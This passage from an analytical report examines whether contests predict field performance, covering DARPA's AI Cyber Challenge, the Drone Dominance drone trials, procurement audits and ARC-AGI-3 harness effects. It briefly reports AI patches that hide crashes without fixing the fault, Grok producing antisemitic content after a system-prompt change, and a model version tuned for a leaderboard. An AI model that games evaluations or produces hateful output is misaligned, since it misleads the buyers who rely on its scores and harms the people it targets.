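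Zhang and colleagues explain that the organizers wanted to discourage spam while still allowing experimentation. That is reasonable in a research contest, but open-source maintainers would penalize wrong patches much more heavily because they have to review each one. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the curl project, which makes a widely used data transfer tool, closed its reward program for bug reports after unconfirmed AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers.

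The five highest-scoring teams differed widely in accuracy:

| Team | Final score | Patches counted | Patches judged accurate | Points lost to the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 37 | 83.8% | 0.1% |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 24 | 79.2% | 0.3% |
| Theori | 210.7 | 63 | 31.7% | 7.2% |
| FuzzingBrain | 153.7 | 60 | 23.3% | 8.1% |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 11 | 100% | 0.1% |

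The penalty moved Theori from second place to third, which cost it $1.5 million in prize money. But Theori still finished well ahead of Shellphish, whose patches were all judged accurate. The organizers also counted redundant patches as inaccurate, so the share of Theori's patches that would have failed in use may be lower than the two-thirds judged inaccurate. Most of Theori's errors also came in bursts on one or two tasks.

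A more serious omission for users concerned patches that fixed the flaw but broke something else in the program. The organizers treated a patch that failed their functionality tests as neutral, so it did not lower the team's accuracy. They reasoned that the systems might not have access to all of a program's tests, and that a developer's own automated checks would catch the problem. This is a fair assumption for a project with good tests, but for a hospital running old, customized software, a patch that stops a device from working could do more harm than the flaw.

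Automated tests also miss many bad patches. Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler AI patching tools the same 63 flaws, then had two reviewers check every patch that passed the automated tests. The reviewers judged 38% of one tool's patches and 46% of the other's to be wrong. One patch stopped an image program from crashing but made it produce the wrong colors at the edges of pictures. Others suppressed a crash without fixing the underlying fault.

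It is unclear how far the contest scores reflect such errors. *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on one of the patching systems, reports that the organizers checked patches by hand after the contest. But Zhang and colleagues list evaluating whether a patch is semantically correct among the directions the contest did not cover. If the hand checks did not affect the scores, the accuracy figures in the table are probably too high.

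Better models have reduced the problem but not eliminated it. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) describes a repeat of the test with ten combinations of models and coding tools that were current in February 2026. The best combination correctly patched about 45 of the 63 flaws, compared with 33 for one of the simpler tools in the earlier test. About 20% of its patches that passed the automated tests were still wrong. The researchers found 145 such patches in all, and the most common fault, in 55 cases, was changing what the program normally did. Models have improved since then, so the error rate has probably fallen further, but a contest that relied on the same automated tests could not measure the drop.

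### Cost, reliability and results on real software

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, taking an average of 45 minutes per patch. It also reports an average cost of about $152 per task. Carney's final presentation, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, explains that this average covers every scoring success, including a correct verdict on somebody else's bug report.

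A buyer would care more about the cost of a working patch. Total spending per accurate patch was about $1,600 for Theori, $2,100 for Trail of Bits and $3,300 for Team Atlanta. These figures include the cost of finding the flaws and are still low compared with many security contracts. They exclude human review, which could add a lot. Zhang and colleagues needed two person-weeks to check the 110 patches from the two simpler tools.

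The ranking largely reflected which systems kept running. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on, but their systems stopped partway through, and Team Atlanta built most of its lead after that. A single basic technique could find about half of the planted flaws, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system which reliably applied such techniques would have finished in the top three. The contest was right to reward reliability, which matters for safety, but it tested that reliability on cloud servers that it provided and later shut down.

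More than half a year after the final, Chin and colleagues found all seven systems largely unusable outside the teams that had built them. The winning system needed over 20 virtual machines in the contest's cloud. Chin and colleagues, who include members of the winning team, adapted it to run without the cloud and found ten previously unknown flaws, three of them of high severity, in eight real programs. The system's techniques therefore worked on real software, but the system had to be adapted first.

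The systems had already found real flaws during the final, when they searched programs that contained these as well as planted ones. DARPA initially counted 18, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that engineers working for a nonprofit reproduced 27 reported problems, but some did not count as security flaws under the affected projects' own policies. The developers of Apache POI, for example, warn users that the program may raise any type of error when it processes a document. A contest can count finding such an error as a success even though the developers have no reason to fix it.

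DARPA then offered the finalists $1.4 million to use their systems on important real software. The teams first had to modify the systems to find real flaws instead of planted ones, handle a wider range of inputs and write readable reports. By March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and earned $830,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Later results do not follow the contest order. FuzzingBrain, which came fourth, has since reported 62 flaws in 26 projects, of which developers have confirmed 43. Woeste credits Team Atlanta with 25 flaws in 16 projects, of which developers have fixed nine and confirmed eight more. A team with many inaccurate patches in the contest could therefore do useful work later, perhaps after fixing whatever had caused them. The totals do not show that FuzzingBrain has the better system, because the teams chose their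 own targets and spent different amounts of effort. They also do not show how many wrong patches the developers had to read.

### DARPA's defense of its challenges

DARPA responds to complaints about missing safety measures by saying that it runs challenges to speed up research, not to approve products. DARPA's *Rules* for its first driverless vehicle race promised no government contract. Route Fifty's *Drive time* (2007) says the Urban Challenge aimed to help develop technology for self-guiding military vehicles. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) lists the agency's aims as attracting more AI developers and earning the respect of fighter pilots, and quotes Javorsek calling the simulation a "limited environment".

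By those aims, the challenges did well. AlphaDogfight's agents could barely fly in late 2019, beat an expert in August 2020 and controlled a real F-16 less than three years after that. Between the AI Cyber Challenge's semifinal and final, the share of planted flaws that teams found rose from 37% to 86%. A contest that had to certify every entry as safe would have attracted fewer teams and taken longer.

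This defense justifies testing without the full range of real hazards, but not leaving out a hazard that would have been easy to score. AlphaDogfight's simulator already calculated the distance between the aircraft at every moment, so DARPA could easily have added a 500-foot limit. The altitude limit did not stop the agents from improving quickly.

The armed forces do not appear to have treated AlphaDogfight as an acceptance test, since extensive flight testing followed it. Heron tried to build on its win. Janes reports that the company turned to small drones and wanted a more direct part in Skyborg, an Air Force program for inexpensive uncrewed aircraft, in which it had held a minor subcontract. The win was reasonable evidence that Heron could train capable agents, but no evidence that one of those agents would be safe in a different aircraft with a different job.

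DARPA's defense is weakest for the AI Cyber Challenge, because the agency presented the results as ready for use. Its director, Stephen Winchell, said that by releasing the systems' code, DARPA was "immediately making these tools available for cyber defenders". The difficulties Chin and colleagues describe suggest that this claim was premature for most defenders.

Buyers have been more cautious. Theori now sells a version of its system and told Cybersecurity Dive that it had signed agreements with fewer than five operators of critical infrastructure. Some operators did not understand how such a system would work in their environment, and others could not get permission to use it. Trail of Bits works with the US Department of Health and Human Services to find flaws in medical devices, and says the project has fixed many of them. The company built a new system for this work because its contest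 entry analyzed source code, while the devices run compiled code, which is much harder for people and AI models to read.

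## From fly-off to fielded system: defense prototype competitions

DARPA can say its challenges were research, but the Pentagon's Drone Dominance contests are purchases, and a company's rank decides how many of its drones the military buys. The $1.1 billion program is for small attack drones that fly into a target and explode. It has four rounds, called Gauntlets, and the first two were held in 2026. Because the Pentagon publishes the rankings and tracks deliveries online, and many companies enter more than once, the contests offer an unusual chance to compare bake-off results with what happened afterward.

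A safe attack drone does not injure the people launching it or strike the wrong target. It also has to work, because troops who depend on it are exposed if it fails.

### Gauntlet 1

Twenty-six companies brought drones to Fort Benning, Georgia, in February and March 2026. Soldiers, Marines and special operations troops flew them after only two hours of training, according to *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners* in the trade magazine Inside Unmanned Systems. They had to find and hit a stationary target up to 10 kilometers away, first with one drone and then with several at once. They also searched for targets in a mock urban area. The companies' own pilots could earn bonus points in an optional test with live warheads.

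Each drone received a score from 0 to 100. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1* reports that the score combined results on the two missions, the operators' ratings, and an estimate of how many drones the company could produce. Skycutter, a British company working with Ukraine's Skyfall, came first with 99.3 points. Its drone receives commands through a fiber-optic cable that unspools behind it for up to 12.4 miles. Neros, a California startup, came second with 87.5.

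Eleven companies won orders, which ranged from up to 2,500 drones for first place to 1,500 for eleventh. Six scored between 70 and 72.9, and the last four were within 0.3 points of one another. Differences that small mean little in an outdoor test. Zoldi reports in *Fly, Rinse, Repeat* that the program's leader, Travis Metz, acknowledged noise from the weather and from differences between operators. Order sizes fell gradually with rank, so a mistake in ranking the winners would change their orders only slightly, but a mistake at the cutoff would deprive a company of an order for 1,500 drones, worth up to $7.5 million.

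The program said on its website that the leaderboard was "a snapshot of how the invited vendors performed" on missions that troops had designed, and that it did not identify the best drones in the industry, according to DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon’s Drone Dominance Program*. It added that fixed-wing drones and quadcopters do well at different things, and that a capable drone could score poorly if it was hard to operate. The Pentagon still ordered thousands of drones based on the results.

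### Deliveries

The Pentagon wanted half of each order within two and a half months and the rest within about five. Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, checked the program's tracker on August 25, more than five months after the contest. The winners had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 drones on order, or 60%. Only three of the 11 companies had completed their orders: Neros, Ukrainian Defense Drones and Griffon Aerospace, which had ranked second, sixth and seventh.

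The military had also not yet accepted many of the delivered drones. The tracker listed every drone from Skycutter, Ukrainian Defense Drones and ModalAI as awaiting inspection. Roblin notes that component problems or bureaucratic delays could explain this. In June, the military had accepted 1,040 of the 2,400 drones that Neros had shipped and none of the 560 from the other winners, according to Breaking Defense's *Under ‘Drone Dominance’ push, Pentagon begins receiving small drones* (2026).

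The number of drones on order is uncertain. In the War Department's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*, Metz said in June that the department had ordered 30,000, but Breaking Defense found only 20,000 on the tracker that month. The third-place company, Napatree, had not yet received an order. Perennial Autonomy, a related company that sells the same drones, later took its place and had delivered none by late August.

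Roblin attributes the delays mainly to a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and other parts from outside China, since US law bars the military from buying drones with many Chinese components. Program officials knew about the shortage and placed large orders partly to encourage companies to make more parts. The delays are therefore weak evidence against the drones or the contest, but they do show how hard it is to judge production from a distance. In this case, past deliveries were a better guide than the evaluators' estimate of capacity. The evaluators had rated Ascent Aerosystems the most production-ready entrant, but it was not among the three that finished on time or soon after. Neros, which finished first, had already filled an earlier Army order ahead of the other contractors.

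A parts shortage can also affect safety. A company that can't get the motor it used in the contest may have to fit another one, so troops receive a drone that differs from the one operators tested. Inspecting the drone for faulty parts can't show whether it would have earned the same score with the new motor.

The program made production part of the next contest, Gauntlet 2. The official terms, S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026), required each finalist to deliver 120 drones at least two weeks before the event. A company that delivered late would lose its place and its payment. Troops then trained and flew with drones from that batch, a better sample of a company's ordinary output than a few carefully built prototypes.

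The requirement was an easy test of mass production, though. All 19 companies that qualified for this stage went on to fly in Gauntlet 2. Neros then received an order for 14,000 drones, more than 100 times as many as it had to deliver to compete.

### Gauntlet 2

The second contest, held at Fort Carson, Colorado, in late summer, had separate rankings for long-range strikes and close-quarters fighting, including inside buildings. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 types of drones from 19 companies. The top five in each ranking won places on the leaderboard, and the Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from them. *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (Terrill, 2026) reports that Neros and Perennial won the two rankings and received orders for 14,000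 and 8,000 drones, respectively.

The table follows Gauntlet 1's winners through their deliveries and into the second contest.

| Gauntlet 1 rank | Company | Score | Order complete by August 25 | Gauntlet 2 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skycutter | 99.3 | No | 4th in long-range strike |
| 2 | Neros | 87.5 | Yes | 1st in close quarters, 3rd in long-range strike |
| 3 | Napatree | 80.3 | No (order went to Perennial) | Perennial: 1st in long-range strike |
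| 4 | ModalAI | 77.7 | No | 5th in close quarters |
| 5 | Auterion | 77.0 | No | Did not place |
| 6 | Ukrainian Defense Drones | 72.9 | Yes | Did not place |
| 7 | Griffon Aerospace | 72.0 | Yes | Did not place |
| 8 | Nokturnal AI | 70.3 | No | Renegade, the drone's developer: did not place |
| 9 | Halo Aeronautics | 70.2 | No | Did not qualify |
| 10 | Ascent Aerosystems | 70.1 | No | Did not place |
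| 11 | Farage Precision | 70.0 | No | Did not qualify |

Seven of the winners competed in Gauntlet 2 under their own names, and three of them (Neros, Skycutter and ModalAI) placed again. Four companies that had missed the first leaderboard also returned under their own names, and three of them (Swarm Defense, Vector and XTEND) placed. These results alone don't show that losing Gauntlet 1 was a better sign than winning it.

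The numbers are much too small for that. Even if the first result had no bearing on the second, the returning losers would do this well or better about 35% of the time. The contests also had different requirements. Gauntlet 1 called for one drone that could do both missions, while Gauntlet 2 let companies enter a specialist for each. Gauntlet 2 also doubled the maximum range, added moving targets, and gave operators several days to learn each system instead of two hours. A drone that had been mediocre overall, or hard to learn, could do much better under these rules.

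The drones had changed too. S2MARTS encouraged vendors to improve their systems even between the qualifying event and the final. The program also banned Chinese motors and batteries, which it had allowed in the first round, so some companies had to replace major parts of a winning design.

Most important, the comparison leaves out the companies that failed to reach Gauntlet 2. In June, companies competed in a qualifying round at Camp Grayling, Michigan, with their own pilots at the controls. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Program Qualifies 48 Companies For Gauntlet 2 Trials* lists the entrants, and Inside Unmanned Systems' *19 Companies Out of 49 Contenders Qualify For Drone Dominance Gauntlet 2* lists those that got through. Combining the lists with the final results gives a fuller picture:

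| Companies | Entered qualifying round | Reached Gauntlet 2 | Placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauntlet 1 winners | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Gauntlet 1 losers | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Probably flying a Gauntlet 1 drone under a new company name | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Newcomers | 27 | 5 | 2 |

Three of nine returning winners eventually placed, as did three of eight returning losers, so the losers' apparent advantage almost disappears. (The table omits Kratos because it appears on one list of Gauntlet 1 entrants but not another. Kratos failed to qualify.) The qualifying round had removed half of the losers but only two of the nine winners. The remaining losers were therefore a select group, and their success in the final is weak evidence about the others.

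Newcomers did far worse than companies with experience of Gauntlet 1. Only five of 27 qualified, compared with 14 of the 20 other companies in the table, and luck alone would rarely produce a gap that large. Experience probably helped. Executives of Performance Drone Works, which lost in Gauntlet 1 and returned, told Inside Unmanned Systems that feedback from operators had taught them how to train soldiers and simplify the steps of a mission, but the company again failed to qualify. The comparison also favors returning companies because the Pentagon had already screened out many weak applicants when it chose Gauntlet 1's entrants from hundreds.

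The evidence for the first ranking is stronger among the winners themselves. The top four drones of Gauntlet 1 all placed in Gauntlet 2, if Perennial's entry counts as Napatree's drone, and the other seven did not. The probability of picking exactly those four at random from the 11 is one in 330. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because anyone who searches a set of results for patterns will find some. But the result suggests that the large gaps at the top of the first leaderboard reflected real differences, while the cutoff at 70 points separated companies that were nearly equal.

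Parts of the Gauntlet 1 score may have been more informative than the total. Military operators rated Napatree's drone highest in Gauntlet 1, followed by Neros's and Skycutter's. The three finished in the same order in Gauntlet 2's long-range strike ranking, which reversed their order by total score. Chance alone would produce that match one time in six. Metz said that operators' answers to the question "Would you take this drone to battle?" had correlated with every other measure. Vector missed the first leaderboard despite ranking well in urban strike, then placed fourth in close quarters. A buyer who wants a drone for one job should probably look at the scores for that job.

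Combat in Ukraine is the closest thing to a field record for several of these drones, and that record does not clearly separate the winners from the losers. Skyfall makes huge numbers of the Shrike, Skycutter's winning entry, for Ukrainian forces. Renegade had delivered 10,000 of its Nightmare drones to Ukraine by February 2026, but the Nightmare came eighth in Gauntlet 1 and did not place in Gauntlet 2. General Cherry, another large Ukrainian supplier, placed in neither contest, even with an American partner in the second. Ukrainian pilots have far more practice than the American operators had, and many of their drones contain Chinese parts, so a drone could do well in Ukraine and poorly in a Gauntlet without either result being wrong.

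### Range, jamming and safety

The clearest improvement between the two contests was in range. Harper quotes officials who said all 11 drones in the long-range contest reached 15 kilometers, whereas only 24% of drones in Gauntlet 1 had reached 10. Some of that gain came from selection, because companies had to show a flight of at least 10 kilometers to qualify and could now enter drones built for distance. The terrain may also have helped, since pine trees at Fort Benning had weakened radio signals. Still, the program made real progress in about six months, and repeated contests with large orders attached are probably a large part of the reason.

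Jamming matters more than range in a war like Ukraine's, where both sides use radio noise to cut the link between pilot and drone. Gauntlet 1 did not include jamming, and Defense Daily's *Drone Dominance Program Round Two Likely To Include More Complex Missions* describes the long-range runs as taking place in a "non-jamming environment". The trees gave an unplanned advantage to drones that could cope with a weak signal or, like Skycutter's, did not depend on radio. But losing signal to trees doesn't test how a drone would handle an enemy that adapts to its frequencies or imitates its navigation signals.

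Accounts differ on whether Gauntlet 1 tested drones at night. Inside Unmanned Systems reports that it did not, but Metz described urban missions by both day and night. Defense Daily mentions an optional night attack that did not count toward the ranking. A buyer should therefore not treat a high Gauntlet 1 score as evidence that a drone works at night.

Gauntlet 2 was meant to fix both omissions. S2MARTS required drones to resist jamming and the loss of satellite navigation, and to operate in all weather and lighting conditions. In the close-quarters qualifying test, a drone had to fly through a window and into the next room amid radio interference like that in a city. Metz had promised that a team from the Pentagon's counter-drone task force would attack the entrants' signals throughout the final. Because the jamming was part of the missions, it would have affected the scores whenever it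 made a drone miss.

It is less clear how closely the jamming resembled an enemy's. Lieutenant Colonel Leo Burkardt, who explained the test design to industry, said that test ranges face tight limits on the signals they may emit and that getting permission from aviation and communications regulators is slow. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II* reports that he had no quick solution. The final ranks do not show how much jamming each drone withstood. Inside Unmanned Systems had suggested that jamming might help fiber-optic drones like Skycutter's, yet Skycutter fell from first to fourth in long-range strike and did not place in close quarters. That could be because its rivals had improved, the jamming was mild, or luck had contributed to its nearly perfect first score.

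With fiber-optic control, a contest entry can also differ from the product a buyer receives. Under Burkardt's plan, a company offering fiber would supply it on only 10% of its drones, and those drones would also need another way to communicate. A score earned with the cable would therefore be a poor guide to how the other 90% perform. The qualifying event sensibly tested such systems both with and without fiber.

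No component of Gauntlet 1's score measured safety directly. Operators might have given poor ratings to a drone that was unpleasant or frightening to fly, but the drone could make up the points elsewhere. The bonus for live warheads rewarded having a working weapon. Seventeen of the 26 companies brought one, including nine of the 11 winners, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase II*.

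Gauntlet 2 added safety requirements that a company had to meet regardless of its other results. Its drone had to fly safely and stably, and its practice munition needed a device that prevents accidental detonation and displays whether the weapon is armed. Before the final, live munitions needed either approval from a joint military safety review or a waiver. These requirements improve on the first round because a company can't offset a dangerous fuse with a high strike rate. But every drone that passes counts as equally safe, and a drone with a waiver can compete without passing the full review.

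The number of flights also limits what the contest can show about rare accidents. The 1,858 sorties averaged 81 for each type of drone. By the rule of three, a drone type that completed 81 flights without a dangerous failure could still have a failure rate of up to about one in 27, at 95% confidence. The Pentagon's announcement, as Harper reports it, included the number of sorties and the distances flown but not the number of dangerous failures.

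Burkardt told companies they could gain an advantage with software that recognizes and follows targets without a pilot. Such software can help a drone finish an attack after jamming cuts its link, which is a strong reason to encourage it. But it could also target the wrong vehicle or person, and none of the qualifying event's pass-or-fail requirements covers that risk. A fair test would include civilian vehicles, friendly troops or other things the drone should leave alone, and record how often it attacks them.

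Burkardt defended the program's speed by saying that it would accept "the 60 percent solution" and work out the rest later. Requirements in Ukraine change about every 45 days, so a military that waits for a perfect drone may get one that is out of date. Troops without any drones are also in danger. This argument is persuasive for range or resistance to jamming, since a drone that sometimes misses is better than none, but it is much weaker for arming devices and target recognition, where unfinished work could kill the drone's own users or bystanders. The program seems to have accepted some of this distinction. NSTXL's *Drone Dominance* lists material on software safety for armed drones among the documents for the Gauntlet 3 round.

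### The Sergeant York gun

Drone Dominance is too recent to have a long field record. The Sergeant York, an Army anti-aircraft gun from the 1980s, shows how a contest winner can fail before it is widely used. The Army wanted an armored vehicle to protect its tanks from low-flying aircraft and helicopters. Ford Aerospace and General Dynamics each built prototypes, which competed in a 1980 shoot-off against target aircraft at Fort Bliss, Texas. The Army chose Ford's gun in 1981 and moved quickly toward production.

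The gun soon had radar and reliability problems. According to a widely repeated account of a 1982 demonstration, it swung its barrels toward a reviewing stand full of officers, and the company blamed water in the electronics. In 1985 the Army tested it in mock battles alongside tanks and helicopters. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger canceled the program that August, after the government had spent about $1.8 billion, and said the gun did not improve enough on existing weapons to justify the further cost.

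The shoot-off may still have picked the better prototype. Some accounts say General Dynamics' entry hit more targets, which would make the choice questionable, but the Army never developed that entry, so nobody knows whether it would have done better in the field. A contest between two guns can show which is better, but not whether either is good enough. To find that out, a buyer has to compare the winner with a fixed standard or with what troops already have, as Weinberger did five years later.

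The threat had also changed. The gun could reach about 4 kilometers, and Soviet helicopters were acquiring missiles that they could fire from farther away. Greater accuracy in the 1980 contest would not have solved that problem. The Army did not hold a second round for the Sergeant York before it committed to production. The Pentagon's plan to repeat its drone contests every six months is a sensible response to this type of failure, because each winner has to face newer rivals and harder missions in the next round.

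### The Army's reconnaissance drone in Ukraine

The Army also held a competition for a small reconnaissance drone that a platoon could carry. After testing prototypes from several companies, it chose a quadcopter from Skydio, a California company, in early 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Skydio's drones were easy to use because they could fly themselves around obstacles, and the company sent many closely related models to Ukraine.

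Skydio's drones did poorly at the front in Ukraine. Russian jamming sent some off course, and the company's chief executive, Adam Bry, conceded to The Wall Street Journal in 2024 that the drone had not been very successful there. He said American drones had a reputation in Ukraine for working less well than others. The Army had selected a drone for its own platoons, using requirements set before the invasion, so the trials may have correctly identified the best drone for the conditions the Army had in mind. Those conditions did not include the intense, constantly changing jamming in Ukraine.

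Skydio sent engineers to Ukraine and built a new model with more resistant radios. The Army held another competition and in November 2024 chose a drone from Teal, which had lost the earlier round. As in the Gauntlets, a company that lost once could win after the requirements and products changed. Teal then entered Gauntlet 2's close-quarters contest and did not place, so its win in reconnaissance did not guarantee success with an attack drone.

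American companies still had difficulty with jamming in 2025. *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (Albon, 2025) describes a four-day trial in Alaska to which five companies brought drones and radio prototypes. Most had never flown their systems outside a laboratory. Several initially struggled to follow routes and keep sight of targets, partly because of the jamming and partly because the technology was immature, though some improved by the end. The officials running the trial wanted to see whether engineers could fix a failure overnight. That ability is particularly useful to know about when a vendor's product will have to keep changing, and a ranking based on a single version of each product would miss it.

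### The missing record

Finding out whether prototype contests predict field performance requires records of what happens to the winners. Drone Dominance's tracker shows how many drones each company has shipped and how many the military has accepted, which is more than most programs publish, but it does not connect a company's score with its drones' later accidents, duds or losses to jamming. The Pentagon plans to buy more than 200,000 drones by the end of the program, so even simple reports from the units that use them could provide far more evidence about rare failures than any Gauntlet.

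Such records are less likely because Drone Dominance buys through other transaction agreements, which fall outside normal procurement rules. GAO says these agreements can attract companies that do not usually work for the government and would otherwise worry about their intellectual property, long delays or special accounting systems. Many of the startups in the Gauntlets fit that description. But GAO has also found that the agreements risk reducing accountability and transparency.

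Auditors have had trouble establishing basic facts about the results. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2021 that the department could not accurately track agreements awarded through consortiums, which are membership groups that a private manager runs for the government. Drone Dominance also uses a consortium. In 2025, GAO concluded that the Pentagon needed better contracting data to judge how effective its other transaction agreements were. These findings show that the department lacked the data to tell whether the prototypes had performed well or badly.

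GAO's April 2026 review of 13 AI acquisitions found a similar gap at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at the General Services Administration. None of the four agencies required officials to record what they had learned, and officials at all four said they had to work out how to buy AI on their own. The 13 cases are not a representative sample, but the lack of a requirement was agency-wide in each case.

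One of the products searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts so that crisis responders could contact those at risk. Veterans Affairs had considered other products before it hired a single vendor to develop this one. It retired the tool in January 2023, before putting it into production, because the tool did not improve on existing methods enough to justify its cost. Officials kept no record of the lessons. The department has several other AI projects for suicide prevention, and their managers could have used a record of what the tool missed, how many false alarms it raised and where it failed to improve on existing methods. Without one, a later buyer could choose a similar product after an impressive demonstration and then discover the same weakness.

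In the other case, the Federal Emergency Management Agency kept using the product, software that identified damaged buildings in aerial images after disasters. Its officials found that the software had difficulty telling types of dwellings apart, and they expected more mistakes in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but did not document the problem. The agency then kept the vendor for another 12 months, during which other staff could have used the software in a new region without knowing about either weakness. Homeland Security said in February 2026 that it had retired the project.

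Maven, the Pentagon's imagery program, came closer to a useful record with its small trial contracts. Such a contract gives a buyer weeks or months of experience with a vendor, including how it handles errors and whether it delivers updates on time. Officials running some of the most sophisticated projects in GAO's sample said that a vendor's service affects results more than the quality of its algorithms, and a bake-off that runs each algorithm once can't measure service.

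Maven's early contracts lacked clear requirements because the Pentagon wanted the technology quickly, and officials could not hold vendors to the weekly deliveries they expected. GAO learned about this from Maven officials who remembered it, but no department policy had required them to write it down for the next buyer.

All four agencies agreed to GAO's recommendation that they collect such lessons and share them through a common repository. Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026.

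## When the system tested is not the system used: language models and chatbots

The vendor of a language model can change its product overnight without delivering anything, whereas a drone maker that fits a new motor after a contest has to ship different hardware, which the buyer can inspect. Officials told GAO that agencies acquire AI as a service, in which the vendor provides capabilities and outputs on an ongoing basis. A contest score for such a service measures its performance only on the day of the test.

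The score also applies only to the configuration tested, which is the exact version of the model and its settings, safeguards and surrounding software. Changing any of these can affect the model's performance and safety, even though the product keeps its name.

### The parts of a configuration

A name such as Claude or ChatGPT covers a series of models, and a vendor may offer several at once. Each runs with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions given before the user's request. A model may also have tools such as web search, which it can use to look up a voting deadline instead of relying on its training data. An effort setting controls how much it reasons before answering. Safeguards such as filters and links to official sources may be part of the vendor's own app rather than the model.

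A buyer can test the right version of a model and still miss a hazard that comes from another part of the system. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok produced antisemitic and pro-Hitler content. According to FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate speech*, this happened after someone apparently added an instruction to Grok's system prompt to "not shy away" from certain claims. xAI later removed the instruction. A buyer who had tested Grok under the earlier prompt would have had little warning.

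Answers also change over time. *How AIs responded to the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (Zhao, 2025) describes a project that put more than 12,000 election questions to 12 models and collected over 16 million responses. The answers shifted noticeably when vendors updated the models and when events changed the race. Some of these shifts are desirable, because a chatbot's answers should change when a candidate withdraws. But a score from the summer may not describe the product in the fall.

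Freezing the tested version would keep the score relevant, but it would also stop the vendor from fixing faults. British police were still searching with a 2020 version of their face recognition software and so missed years of improvements.

### The two ARC-AGI-3 setups

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, shows how much the software around a model can matter. The player has to work out each game's rules and goal by trial and error, and is scored on how efficiently it plays compared with humans. The software that connects a model to the games is called a harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the harness sets the model's tools, its memory between requests and how it handles a long record.

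The benchmark's operator, ARC Prize, originally ran every model in the same simple harness. In July 2026 OpenAI objected that this hid what its models could do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with compaction, which summarizes old material. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

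According to The Decoder, ARC Prize responded that it uses a standard approach without vendor-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. OpenAI benefits from settings that raise its scores, but it also uses them in its own products. A buyer who plans to use those products would learn more from OpenAI's version of the test, while ARC Prize's would be more useful to one who plans to connect several vendors' models to its own simple software.

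ARC Prize now reports both. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The second, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long records. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives that model's scores and the cost of each run:

| Effort setting | Standard score | Adapted score | Standard cost (rounded) | Adapted cost (rounded) |
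|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Changing the effort setting moved the score by 45 points in the standard harness and only 3 in the adapted one. A buyer who saw the model score 98.0% at low effort might reasonably conclude that low effort was good enough, but the score could be closer to 17.5% if the buyer's software discarded the model's reasoning. Lowering the effort would not have saved money either, since maximum effort was cheapest in both harnesses, probably because a model that reasons less wastes more moves.

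In November 2026, which of two leading models looked better also depended on the setup. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in the adapted harness and 70.3% in the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard harness, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

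In the standard harness, Claude led by 8.7 points. Comparing each model's highest score instead puts GPT-6.2 Astra ahead by 21 points, but those scores come from two different tests. Claude might also do better in software adapted to it, but it could at best tie GPT-6.2 Astra's highest score, which was 100%.

A harness can change how vendors rank because it affects some models more than others. Changing the harness moved GPT-6.2 Astra's score by 29.7 points, more than three times Claude's lead. Giving every vendor the same harness does not solve this, because it can still suit one model better than another. If vendors supply their own, they could tune them to the test, much as Meta tuned a special version of Llama 4 for Chatbot Arena.

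A buyer needs the ranking for the software it will use, but neither ranking is evidence about safety. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals and do not represent the real world's complexity.

### Overall rank and rates of guessing

Even when the configuration stays the same, a model's rank for general ability may not match its rank on a property that matters for safety, such as whether it declines to answer when it lacks the information. A benefits officer will look elsewhere if the model gives no answer, but may act on a confident wrong one.

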